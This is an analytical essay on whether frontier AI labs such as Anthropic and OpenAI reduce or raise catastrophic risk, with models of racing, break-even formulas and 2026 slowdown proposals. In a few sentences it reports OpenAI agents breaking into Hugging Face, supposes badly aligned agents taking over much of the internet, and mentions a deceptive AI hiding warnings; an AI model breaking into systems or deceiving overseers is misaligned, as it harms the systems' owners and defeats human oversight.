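Cappelen and colleagues are right about the last row, where failure is certain, and about the 20-year case, where it is only very likely, so their argument can hold even if the first premise is somewhat doubtful. But if people find a lasting solution within about 12 years, the measure does good. A better measure that cut the yearly chance to 1% would reduce the expected damage over 20 years from 4.7 to 1.9. As in the race between companies, a large improvement in safety is much more likely to do good than a small one.

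The second premise also has a limit, because once AI can kill everyone, a later failure can't kill a larger share of people, and people get to live in the meantime. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge in a note that if damage has a maximum, their argument applies only until AI is powerful enough to cause it. They doubt there is one, because AI could also enslave or torture people.

A LessWrong commenter objected that Cappelen and colleagues had overlooked pausing, which the commenter considered the main safety measure people argue for. Their third premise is false of a pause, since a pause keeps the climber near the ground. Cappelen and colleagues do, though, list a ban on certain kinds of AI research among the possible consequences of their argument. The argument therefore counts against safety techniques that allow further progress, but not against restraint.

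Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that preventing small accidents also removes warnings that might persuade the public to support a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, find this intuitively appealing but doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come. They also expect companies to dismiss a small accident as a glitch they can fix. A large accident may come too late, and a deceptive AI might give no warning. People who had done nothing to prevent an accident would also have little credibility when they used it to demand a ban.

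Some people also worry that a nearly aligned AI could be worse than one with no interest in people. An indifferent AI might kill everyone, but an AI that cared about keeping people alive and had the wrong idea of a good life might keep them in terrible conditions indefinitely. Both outcomes are existential catastrophes, so safety research could make a catastrophe less likely and still increase expected suffering. This worry applies mainly to research that gives AI systems human values, since better monitoring or security could prevent a catastrophe without bringing an AI's values closer to ours.

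## How a lab's net effect on risk is estimated

People who accept the premise judge a frontier lab by its net effect on risk, which is the danger its safety work removes minus the danger it adds by speeding up capabilities progress. They measure both against a world in which the lab doesn't exist.

Cumulative hazard, H, puts the two sides in the same unit. A lab changes it by roughly

a × v − c × H.

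- a is the number of months by which the lab brings the end of the dangerous period nearer. Months that rivals would have gained without it don't count.
- v is the value of a month, the hazard that one more month would have saved.
- c is the share of the total hazard that the lab removes through its own safety research and its influence on rivals and governments. What the same staff and money would have achieved elsewhere has to come off this figure.

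The lab lowers the risk if c is greater than a × v/H.

People can easily apply the counterfactual test to a lab's models but not its safety work, or the other way round. A lab's defenders may say that someone else would soon have built its models, while crediting it with every safety technique it published. Its critics may do the reverse. Christiano ran into this problem when he defended RLHF.

### An imaginary lab

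Suppose a hypothetical lab brings the end one month nearer. In Gan's scenario, the total hazard, H, is 1.39 when labs race at full speed, and a month is worth 0.083, so the lab must remove 0.083/1.39, or about 6%, of the total hazard to break even. That takes about three extra weeks of safety learning at Gan's usual rate, if researchers finish it before the dangerous period begins and every lab uses it. Three weeks can make up for a lost month because an earlier end also means less time spent with dangerous models.

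Suppose the chance of catastrophe without the lab is 75%, and the lab removes 8% of the hazard. The first row of the table shows the result, and each later row changes the assumptions.

| | Months nearer (a) | Hazard removed (c) | Change in H | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 | 8% | −0.028 | 74.3% |
| The lab speeds up progress by two months | 2 | 8% | +0.055 | 76.3% |
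| Two months, but rivals would have supplied three quarters of that | 0.5 | 8% | −0.070 | 73.2% |
| Half of its safety work would have happened elsewhere | 1 | 4% | +0.027 | 75.7% |
| Its safety work protects only its own models, a third of the danger | 1 | 2.7% | +0.046 | 76.1% |
| Its safety results arrive three months before the end | 1 | 6% | 0.000 | 75.0% |

Several of these changes reverse the verdict, and none is far-fetched. Publishing safety techniques instead of keeping them secret can be enough to change a lab's estimated net effect from harmful to beneficial. The last row is exactly neutral because three quarters of the danger falls in the final three months, so late results can still reduce most of it.

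The first row also assumes that the lab speeds up the whole industry. If the lab brings only its own models forward by a month and rivals don't react, it adds a third as much hazard and breaks even at 2%.

The break-even share hardly depends on how dangerous AI is. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, Gan's value of a month falls from 0.083 to 0.017, but H falls in the same proportion, to 0.29, so the lab still has to remove about 6% of the hazard to break even. Two people who disagree about the chance of catastrophe could therefore agree on whether a lab is good or bad on balance, though not on how much its effect matters.

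The length of the dangerous period matters more. If takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18, a month is worth 0.104 and the lab must remove 7.5%. If it lasts nine months, a month is worth about 0.046 and the lab must remove only 3.3%, because the same danger is spread over less time and each month of exposure is worse. If safety research achieved nothing, the lab would help just by being fast.

### Finding values for the inputs

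Estimates of acceleration differ widely even for a single product. Christiano put the acceleration from ChatGPT at one to four weeks, and Habryka put it at eight to sixteen weeks. At 0.083 a month, OpenAI would have had to remove about 1% to 6% of the total hazard to make up for ChatGPT on Christiano's estimate, and 11% to 22% on Habryka's.

The value of a month also depends on when the lab causes the acceleration. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but thinks current models are so informative that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a month of acceleration in 2023 did much less harm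 than one would today. This conclusion is convenient for Anthropic, which was trying to reach the frontier in 2023, and Soares argued at the time that researchers still had plenty to learn from existing models. Still, timing does matter, and a fair estimate would give different months different values.

It is even harder to estimate how much safety work reduces risk, because it is difficult to measure even how much safety research a lab does. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* predicts that regulators will struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, partly because most projects will involve both. It proposes requiring labs to spend a minimum share of their compute on research whose code and results they publish. A lab that used this compute for capabilities would fund the work alone but share the benefit with its competitors. That would discourage cheating,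 but it wouldn't show how much the published research reduces risk.

A lab's influence on its rivals can reduce risk or increase it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. He says other companies then almost always become more interested in those practices. He believes a leading company has more of this influence, but concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

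In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that a company at the frontier encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices. He points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can also spread good practices from second place. He worries a little that candidates praise a practice to seem a good fit, which would mislead rival companies about how much it matters to recruits. Both accounts are plausible. Amodei has seen the recruitment effect directly, but he has an obvious interest in believing that it is large.

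A single model release can both raise and lower risk. *was releasing claude 3 net negative*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers whether a strong Anthropic model made OpenAI less safe. It argues that the release was unlikely to speed up OpenAI's next model, but that OpenAI might invest less in alignment if its lead shrank. It also argues that Anthropic's presence at the frontier had improved OpenAI's alignment research and commitments. These are one person's judgements, but they cover the right effects to look for.

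A lab's influence on policy can also reduce or increase risk. The lab may persuade officials to regulate, or its visible safety effort may reassure them that they don't need to. One successful law could easily outweigh all the other effects in the estimate, and it is hard to say which lab, if any, deserves credit for it.

### Three labs and one prize

The example treated a lab's speed as fixed, but labs choose their speed partly in response to each other. Gan models this choice for three identical labs in a paper on racing. Each lab puts 5% of its compute into safety research and decides how to divide the rest between capability research and serving customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys all three, and each lab causes a third of the total hazard.

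The labs also compete for a prize, such as commercial leadership. A year's lead over a rival multiplies a lab's odds of beating that rival by 2.5, so a lab that is a year ahead of two equal rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with one third when all three arrive together.

Gan then asks how much hazard a month must save before a lab will accept the delay. Let N be the number of labs and r the monthly discount rate, which measures their impatience. Let κ be the sensitivity of the odds to a month's lead, and π the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. A lab that delays by a month gives up

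r + κ × π × (N − 1)/N,

where the first term is the cost of waiting and the second is the lost chance of winning. In return it avoids only v/N of the hazard, because its own models carry only that share. Multiplying both sides by N shows that the lab accepts the delay if

v ≥ N × r + κ × π × (N − 1).

With Gan's values, this is 3 × 0.0025 + 0.075 × 0.5 × 2, or about 0.083. A common rule that slows every lab equally doesn't change any lab's chance of winning, and it avoids the whole hazard v. The labs would therefore jointly agree to wait another month whenever v is at least r, which is 0.0025, whereas a racing lab would wait only for a safety gain 33 times as large.

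| | Compute for capability research | Time to the endpoint | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, with a prize that doesn't reward speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

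Gan assumed that racing labs use half of their compute for capability research and chose κ to make that their best choice, so the first row is an input to the model rather than a prediction. Comparing it with the other rows is more informative, though the comparison depends on the same assumptions. The last two rows also assume that the number of labs doesn't affect the total danger at a given speed. When Gan instead fixes the danger of each lab, extra labs still raise the total risk in the cases he calculates.

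This race makes safety research less effective than the simple balance implies. In Gan's model, if every lab must put 25% of its compute into safety research, the racing labs put all the rest into capability research and leave nothing for customers. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%. Adding a common rule on speed lowers it to 4.1%. When Gan makes each month of safety research more productive, the labs in most cases respond by speeding up, which cancels between 26% and 34% of the benefit.

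This is another example of risk compensation, and a similar loss could change the judgement about the imaginary lab. If the lab removes 8% of the hazard but its rivals cancel 30% of that reduction, the remaining reduction is 5.6%, slightly less than the lab needs to break even.

The same problem limits how much credit a lab can claim for spreading good practice. In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. Gan argues that the accord can lower risk by improving safety work but won't slow the race, because it leaves each company free to choose its speed.

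A lower starting risk makes the race less damaging. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, a common rule cuts it by 21 percentage points, to 3.8%, compared with a cut of 69 points if the chance is 75%. The reward for arriving first also explains less of the labs' haste when the starting risk is lower. Removing that reward would close 69% of the gap between racing and a common rule at 25%, compared with 91% at 75%. The rest of the gap comes from each lab ignoring the danger it imposes on the others.

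### If one lab stops

Labs often defend their work by arguing that if they stopped, a less careful lab would lead. Lawfare quotes Anthropic's version, which begins "if powerful AI is coming regardless" and concludes that safety-focused labs should be at the frontier. The argument holds only if rivals would fill most of the gap left by a lab that stopped, and would be more dangerous than that lab.

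Gan calculates what happens when one of the three racing labs holds back and the others choose their best response.

| Capability research at the restrained lab | At each rival | Chance of catastrophe | If all three held back equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

One lab's restraint achieves 27% to 30% of what the same rule would achieve if every lab followed it. This supports the labs' complaint that acting alone is far less effective than acting together. The chance of catastrophe still falls by 18 percentage points when one lab almost stops, so the result doesn't support the stronger claim that acting alone is useless or harmful.

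Much of that fall follows from the model's assumptions. If the rivals had stayed at 50%, the risk would still have dropped to about 61%, because the restrained lab's third of the danger almost disappears. The remaining four points come from the rivals slowing down, which they do because each now has one serious competitor instead of two. Gan finds that when the prize is smaller, rivals may respond to a little restraint by speeding up.

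The model also has no way for rivals to take over the restrained lab's staff, chips or investors, and this is how most people imagine replacement happening. A simple test adds it. Let g be the share of the lab's progress that rivals replace, and k how dangerous a unit of their progress is compared with the lab's own. If nothing else changes, stopping lowers the total hazard when

g × k < 1.

If rivals replace half of the progress a lab would have made, they have to be more than twice as dangerous as that lab before its stopping does harm. If they replace 90%, they only have to be about 11% more dangerous. The argument against stopping is therefore quite strong when replacement is nearly complete and weak when it isn't, so it isn't enough to say that other labs are less careful.

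Stopping could also deprive rivals of safety knowledge. In Gan's model the restrained lab continues its safety research, which is roughly what Soares asked labs to do. For the risk to return to 75%, the remaining labs would have to be about two thirds more dangerous than he assumes, which is equivalent to losing six months of safety learning. Closing an average lab would almost certainly not have that effect, but closing one might if it produced much of the world's useful safety research and could not do so without building frontier models.

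### How far rivals fill the gap

A leader's work helps trailing rivals progress faster. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States is four to eight months ahead of China in AI capabilities, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted. Much of China's progress comes from using American algorithms and from distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. If this is right, the usual method of estimating how soon the next competitor would replace the leader, based on how far behind it is, gives too short a time.

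A one-year delay may matter. In Gan's model, a common rule that delays the endpoint by at most 12 months cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%. But this requires all the American labs to slow down. A single lab also has American rivals, which are much closer behind. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that others will find it hard to catch up. If so, one of them could stop without delaying the frontier much, because the other would continue.

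However, the survivor might have less reason to hurry. Gan's formula with a single lab gives 0.0025, the same threshold as a common rule, because no other lab is left to take the prize. That result is too optimistic for a company with impatient investors and a Chinese rival a few months behind. Still, it shows that a rival could take the leader's position without matching its speed, whereas the "less careful rival" argument usually assumes it would do both.

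*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes an even stronger incentive to race. A racer compares moving first with letting a rival move first. The catastrophe would hit both of them either way, so it cancels out of the comparison and only the prize is left. This reasoning is valid if the rival is certain to go ahead and just as likely to cause the catastrophe. But if stopping makes the catastrophe even slightly less likely, the risk no longer cancels out, and the stakes are so high that this slight difference may outweigh the prize.

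Whether a rival goes ahead is partly its own choice. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that can each race towards superintelligence or pause, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The result depends on how far ahead the leader is and how bad each country thinks a loss of control would be, compared with the benefit of winning safely.

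When both countries fear a catastrophe enough, each pauses out of self-interest. When they are nearly level and fear it less, both race. In between, each would pause if it trusted the other to do the same. The labs worry about a fourth case, in which the leader pauses because it expects to win anyway, but the country behind races because it sees a small chance to overtake and doesn't fear a catastrophe enough to give up that chance. Roussel and colleagues assumed the 15% after looking at surveys of researchers, and their preprint can't establish which of these situations the United States and China are in. But it does make the argument more specific, because someone who says that China would race on should explain why China would fear a catastrophe less, or hope to gain more.

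Fear of replacement gives labs a reason to race. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American labs and policymakers worry that slowing down alone would cede the frontier to China. It also quotes Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee, as saying that survival depends on coordinating to slow the race. A lab can consistently believe both, because the worry is only about slowing down alone, and a lab that does should want a binding rule and work for one. Readers of *when ai builds itself anthropic institute linkpost* pressed Anthropic on this after it warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. One asked why the company couldn't take steps towards coordination on its own, such as giving outsiders the right to sue if it weakened its safety policy.

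### When every lab publishes

Publishing capability research seems to increase risk because it speeds up rivals, and Soares wanted labs to stop doing it. Gan reaches the opposite conclusion for an ideal case in which every lab immediately publishes every capability finding. The labs then share one frontier, so none can get ahead by moving faster. Any lab that advances the frontier also makes everyone's models more dangerous, including its own. Each lab therefore wants the same slow pace that a common rule would set.

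Gan's result is not a reason for one lab to publish its training methods alone, because it holds only if all the labs take part, with no delay and no private research. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals who could read the findings. A lab that published alone would speed up its competitors without removing their reason to race. Soares's advice is therefore better for a single lab, even if Gan is right about the industry as a whole.

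### Limits of the model

Gan's racing results depend on the same scenario inputs as his other papers, and some don't hold when those inputs change. If the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, or the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no value of κ makes labs choose to spend half their compute on capability research. The modelled labs also pick one research share and keep it throughout, so they can't race early and then slow down when the danger becomes obvious, as OpenAI partly did after the Hugging Face break-in.

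Gan assumes that all labs are equally careful, which is the most serious omission for the "less careful rival" argument. He also assumes that the danger ends at the endpoint, so it makes no difference to humanity which lab wins. His figures therefore leave out any benefit from a particular lab controlling the first superintelligence, and someone who supports a lab mainly for that reason would have to add the benefit separately.

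Gan's common rule is also best only for the labs, because it maximises the value of their businesses and leaves out both the losses a catastrophe would cause everyone else and the benefits customers get from better AI. Counting those losses would favour a slower pace, and counting the benefits would probably favour a faster one. The common rule delays the endpoint by 51 months, and Bostrom would want to count the people who die in that time. Customers would get more compute during the delay, but weaker models.

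In his paper on deadlines, Gan estimates what customers would lose if a developer first devoted all its compute to safety research and then resumed development. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 8%, even if safety research were noticeably less productive than in his baseline. Customers would lose everything they would have received in the first two years, and 13% of the value of the first five. Gan reports the risk and the loss to customers separately and doesn't say how much safety would justify the loss.

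## How the premise is applied to Anthropic, OpenAI and the people who work there

Anthropic is a hard case for the premise because its founders accept much of it and started a frontier lab anyway. They left OpenAI after a dispute with its leaders and founded the company in 2021, saying they wanted to put safety first. One key goal in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is to "differentially accelerate" safety work, which is the relative version of the premise in almost Bostrom's words. The company also kept most of its capabilities research unpublished to avoid speeding up capabilities progress. Its critics ask why people who believed this would build some of the strongest models in the world.

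### Why a safety company builds frontier models

One reason Anthropic gave for building large models is that safety researchers need them. It argued that the most serious dangers may appear only in AI close to human level. Some safety methods, such as debate and Constitutional AI, work only on large models. In Constitutional AI, a model critiques and revises its own answers according to written principles. Researchers also need to see how a method's results change as models grow. The company expected that if large models are very dangerous, only experiments on large models could show it. Access to another company's model wouldn't be enough, because some of this research requires retraining a model or looking inside it.

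This amounts to claiming that dS/dC is positive, which Soares disputed. Even if the claim is right, it supports training strong models more than selling them. Anthropic kept its first Claude for research and began deploying it only when the gap to publicly available models had narrowed. But a company that needs large sums for its experiments will find it hard to avoid selling the results. In April 2023, a leaked Anthropic pitch to investors described a model ten times as capable as the strongest of the day, which would require spending a billion dollars over 18 months.

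Anthropic admitted to a trade-off. It wanted to avoid speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology, but it also didn't want excessive caution to leave the most careful researchers working on systems far behind the frontier.

Amodei also argues that good practice spreads, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Besides the effect on recruitment, he expects rivals to adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them, and the public to oversee AI better if companies share detailed analyses of its risks. He says the aim was to make the overall risk lower than it would be if Anthropic didn't exist. The company's critics apply the same counterfactual test but disagree with him about the inputs.

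In *Anthropic*, his notes on the 2023 essay, Matuschak found the essay unpersuasive because it didn't discuss anyone's incentives. He wrote that founders, funders and employees would all face strong pressure to accelerate, so a claim that they would resist it needed a long justification. He also wanted to know why other labs would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work. Amodei's account of recruitment partly addresses that question, but the concern about incentives has become more pressing because Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026.

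Whether the strategy makes sense also depends on how hard alignment is. Anthropic described three kinds of scenario:

- In optimistic scenarios, existing techniques such as RLHF are already largely sufficient. The company's effect on existential risk is then small either way.
- In intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is plausible but enough research can prevent it. Anthropic expected to do the most good here.
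- In pessimistic scenarios, nobody can control a system much more capable than people. The company's job is then to gather evidence of this and persuade the world to stop.

In a pessimistic scenario, safety research hardly lowers the risk, so the absolute version of the premise is close to correct and a frontier lab is useful mainly as a source of warnings. Anthropic wrote that it should always act as though it might be in such a scenario until it had sufficient evidence to the contrary. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei's more recent writing assumes a milder world, where competent operations and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable. He considers the "top" that Anthropic is racing towards woefully inadequate, and if he is right, rivals who copied it would gain little safety in return for a faster race.

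### The case that its founders made things worse

Remmelt Ellen, who has long worked with aspiring safety researchers, made the most detailed case against Anthropic in 2025. He called its founders moderate accelerationists and said he was arguing one side. He thinks that scaling up OpenAI's GPT models and then founding a competitor outweighed anything else they could have done.

For the first, he relies on a book by the journalist Karen Hao. According to Hao, Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new supercomputer, at a time when researchers considered a few dozen a lot. Some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually. Amodei argued that OpenAI should build the model as fast as possible but not release it immediately, so that its lead would leave time for safety work. Instead, OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020, and Amodei apparently felt that Altman,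 OpenAI's chief executive, had misled him. Several of Anthropic's future founders had also published the scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves with more data, computing power and parameters. Ellen asks why anyone who wanted gradual progress would show competitors how to go faster.

Ellen guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. The usual defence is that somebody else would soon have built one, but Ellen answers that Google had invented the underlying technology and still didn't commit to it. After GPT-3, Google's head of AI research urged his division to pool its computing power for one giant model, but the company's leaders didn't agree until ChatGPT frightened them. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China could have raised a billion dollars for such a project without a clear idea of the product.

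This is decent evidence that the timing wasn't inevitable, but it doesn't show that dangerous AI will arrive years sooner. According to Hao, researchers at Google, DeepMind and Meta were already asking for the computing power to do the same thing, so they could have moved quickly once their leaders agreed and made up some of the delay. Christiano also saw GPT-3 as a likely source of acceleration, so he and Ellen disagree more about how much acceleration there was than about its source.

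The evidence on Anthropic's own products is weaker. In July 2023, the company offered a model that could read about 75,000 words at once, roughly three times as much as ChatGPT. Claude 3 Opus became popular with programmers in 2024, and later that year Anthropic was the first to release an agent that could operate a computer's browser. Ellen grants that none of these was a major advance on the state of the art, and that Anthropic has been less reckless than OpenAI.

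His verdict depends heavily on how much credit the safety research deserves. He left the technical work out because he saw no breakthrough in it and doubts that anyone can keep AGI under control. On that view, safety research removes almost none of the hazard, so any acceleration makes a lab harmful on net. An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 replied that he and Ellen disagreed about whether the company had published any important safety research, and that he didn't consider Hao a reliable source on Anthropic. He gave no details, saying he lacked time and that much of what he knew was private.

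Several of the charges don't depend on the premise. Someone who thinks faster AI progress is harmless could still object to a company that misled its supporters.

| Claim about Anthropic | Does it rest on the premise? | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Its founders did harm by scaling up GPT-3 | Yes | How soon others would have done it |
| Competing with OpenAI sped up the race | Yes | How rivals changed their spending and release dates |
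| It let supporters believe it would stay behind the frontier | No, on trust | What its leaders told them |
| It weakened its safety policy | No, on a promise | The successive versions of the policy |
| It resisted legal accountability | No, on trust | Its lobbying record |
| Its safety research needs frontier models | It disputes part of the premise | Whether older models would have given the same results |

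The last charge of bad faith concerns SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required developers to take reasonable care against critical harms. Anthropic opposed letting the state enforce safety standards before any harm had occurred, arguing that nobody yet knew the best practices. After the bill was amended, Anthropic gave it lukewarm support, and the governor vetoed it.

### What Anthropic promised

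Dustin Moskovitz, one of Anthropic's first investors, reportedly believed that the company had a policy of not advancing the frontier. When a LessWrong commenter raised this with several employees, some replied that it had never been an explicit commitment, though it might have described the company's priorities for a while. The wording of the 2023 essay supports their account, since Anthropic promised there to be "thoughtful" about demonstrating frontier capabilities, which is much weaker than promising never to build them. Still, people who invested in the company or joined it partly because they believed it had committed to not advancing the frontier have a fair complaint if its leaders knew about the misunderstanding and didn't correct it.

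Anthropic's written promises are easier to check. In September 2023, it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, promising not to go beyond certain levels of capability until it had adequate safeguards. This may be the best example of the Race to the Top. OpenAI and DeepMind soon published policies of their own, although the British government had also asked leading companies for them before a summit. Christiano supported such policies because they made protective measures urgent and a pause more likely if those measures weren't ready. Ellen thought the policies that had spread were weak self-regulation that would delay real regulation.

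Anthropic later loosened the policy. It had promised to define the safeguards for its fourth level of danger by the time it reached the third. In May 2025 it treated Claude Opus 4 as a third-level model without having published that definition, and a spokesperson called the 2023 version of the policy outdated. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

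The new condition replaces a strict rule of thumb with the argument that a less careful rival would take the lab's place. That argument is sometimes right, but the condition is a much weaker restraint than the rule because a lab can nearly always find a rival close behind. If rivals do copy Anthropic's practices, they can also copy this condition.

The change also matters to employees who tied their own conduct to the policy. The employee who answered Ellen had written down conditions under which he would resign, including a severe or wilful violation of the policy. Another commenter asked what could count as a violation if the company could rewrite the policy whenever it became too costly. This is a good question, because employees can learn from a promise the company can revise through its own procedures only how it will make decisions, not what it will decide.

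### OpenAI's case for building early

OpenAI made a different argument for speed. In a 2023 essay on planning for AGI, Altman wrote that many people at the company thought the safest combination was for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly. He argued that an early start would make coordination easier and leave less of a compute overhang. Progress near dangerous levels would then be slower, giving researchers more time to solve safety problems by experiment.

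This is the overhang argument, used as a reason to hurry. Christiano, who once worked at OpenAI, wrote that the effect seemed real in hindsight. He guessed that it outweighed the entire benefit of the extra safety work people would have done if AI had progressed more slowly five years earlier.

The weak point of this argument is the supply of chips. If manufacturers would have made the same number of chips whatever AI companies did, using them early leaves fewer for a sudden jump. But AI companies are now large customers. Ellen points out that when Microsoft built data centres for OpenAI, it bought more chips from Nvidia, and Nvidia expanded production. If so, an early start leaves the world with more chips at the dangerous stage, and progress at that stage may be faster than otherwise.

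When chips later became scarce, Altman tried to persuade the United Arab Emirates to invest enormous sums in making more, which fits his argument badly. He could correctly reply that chips in constant use don't, by definition, create an overhang, but they still speed up progress at every stage, including the one he wanted to be slow.

The slow stage has not arrived so far either. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. In November the evaluator METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*. This doesn't refute Altman's argument, because progress might have been even more abrupt after a late start, but people who accepted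 faster progress in 2023 in return for a gentle approach to AGI have not got that gentle approach.

### Slowing down in 2026

OpenAI delayed training runs after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Employees of AI companies had already published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" in July, and in September Amodei used the same phrase for his own proposal. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote. He was worried about the acceleration, and also that a group of agents as badly aligned as OpenAI's but more capable could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. He thought every frontier lab should act as if the break-in had happened to it.

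Amodei proposed three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators employee-level access to check what it was really doing. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law stood in the way. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately. He said that pacing meant taking enough time over each model to align and safeguard it, not halting training.

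The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Altman as agreeing with Amodei and saying that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks. Altman also promised access for outside evaluators. Alberto reports that Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were less receptive. Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins", and Xi called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". Xi had some reason to be suspicious, because Amodei also wanted to keep advanced chips from China and prevent it from taking the lead during a slowdown.

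At the end of November, Amodei announced steps Anthropic would take by itself. According to The Straits Times, the company postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait longer if its safety work isn't good enough by then. It also paused the general release of new frontier models. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

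Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was almost speechless at the 14 days. He had already compared Amodei's September proposal to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour when the only safe choice was to stop. He now thought slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison. He assumed, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from extremely capable AI.

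If each 14-day wait delayed the next model by its full length, six waits would add up to a 12-week delay. Gan's racing scenario gives a rough idea of what that could be worth.

| Wait for each of six models | Total delay | Chance of catastrophe (75% without) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, Anthropic alone | 2.8 months | About 73% |
| 14 days, every lab | 2.8 months | About 69% |
| 60 days, every lab | 12 months | About 47% |

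The first row assumes that Anthropic causes a third of the danger and that its rivals don't react. The last row uses Gan's result for a 12-month delay under a common rule. All three rows probably overstate the policy's benefit, because researchers can keep using the previous model during the 14-day wait, so the next model is delayed by less than 14 days. Häggström is right that the voluntary version is tiny, but his point doesn't apply to the proposed law, and Amodei presents the 14 days as an experiment that Anthropic may extend.

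Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* raises the problem of checking any of this. No outsider saw the original November date or will see training begin in January, and Anthropic decides when its safety work is good enough. The 14-day rule exempts safety research, and Anthropic also decides which projects qualify. That exemption could be large, because it is hard to sort research into safety and capabilities. Evaluators with employee-like access should be able to catch an obvious violation, but they would also have trouble classifying research that contributes to both.

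Some evidence suggests that the training delay was real. Anthropic told investors in its October 26 prospectus that it had recently postponed a training run by more than a month to protect its models from theft. Tech Trenches considers this credible because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. Anthropic also warned in the prospectus that safety measures could slow it down relative to its competitors. Amodei has said that holding back another model, Mythos, from February to June probably gave up much of a lead of several months. However, the company released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay and two more models ten days before its shares began trading, so the delays mainly affected later products.

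Amodei says the training delay allowed Anthropic to move people to security and monitoring, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. The number alone is weak evidence about risk, because nobody outside the company knows how serious the issues were. His account does suggest that a delay helps partly by freeing staff. If so, Anthropic could also have made some of this progress earlier by hiring more security engineers, without a delay.

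### Do the labs now accept half of the premise?

Anthropic and OpenAI always agreed that safety progress is good. Their position changed in 2026, when both companies' leaders said that capabilities were advancing too fast for safety to keep up and that slowing down would reduce the risk. If they meant the whole industry, they were accepting the half of the premise that labs used to resist, that capabilities progress is bad.

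They accept it only for the present, however, because Amodei still thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little. If critics such as Ellen and Soares are right that the harm began years ago, Anthropic left researchers with less time than they needed and is now asking to recover some of the time lost.

The labs also accept a slowdown only if everyone joins in. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that the benefits are great, and he believes safe AI is possible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe AI was impossible. Wanting a slowdown only if everyone joins in is consistent, and the racing labs in Gan's model behave the same way.

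But Anthropic's recent conduct goes slightly further than its stated position requires. If its own speed did no harm because rivals would fill the gap, delaying a model alone would not make the world safer. Its leaders evidently think some delay is worthwhile even if no other lab joins in, perhaps because a stolen or misaligned Claude would be dangerous whatever OpenAI does. Since they have accepted this for six weeks, their remaining disagreement with people like Häggström is about how long to delay. Settling it requires estimates of how much researchers would learn from each further week and how fast rivals would catch up, and Anthropic hasn't published any.

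### Whether to work at a lab

The same disagreement arises when people decide where to work. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do good, continued to list jobs at Anthropic after many in the safety community had begun to doubt the company. The Anthropic roles it lists are mainly those with some connection to safety. This approach applies the relative version of the premise to individual jobs, judging each by what it adds to safety and to capabilities rather than by the employer's overall effect.

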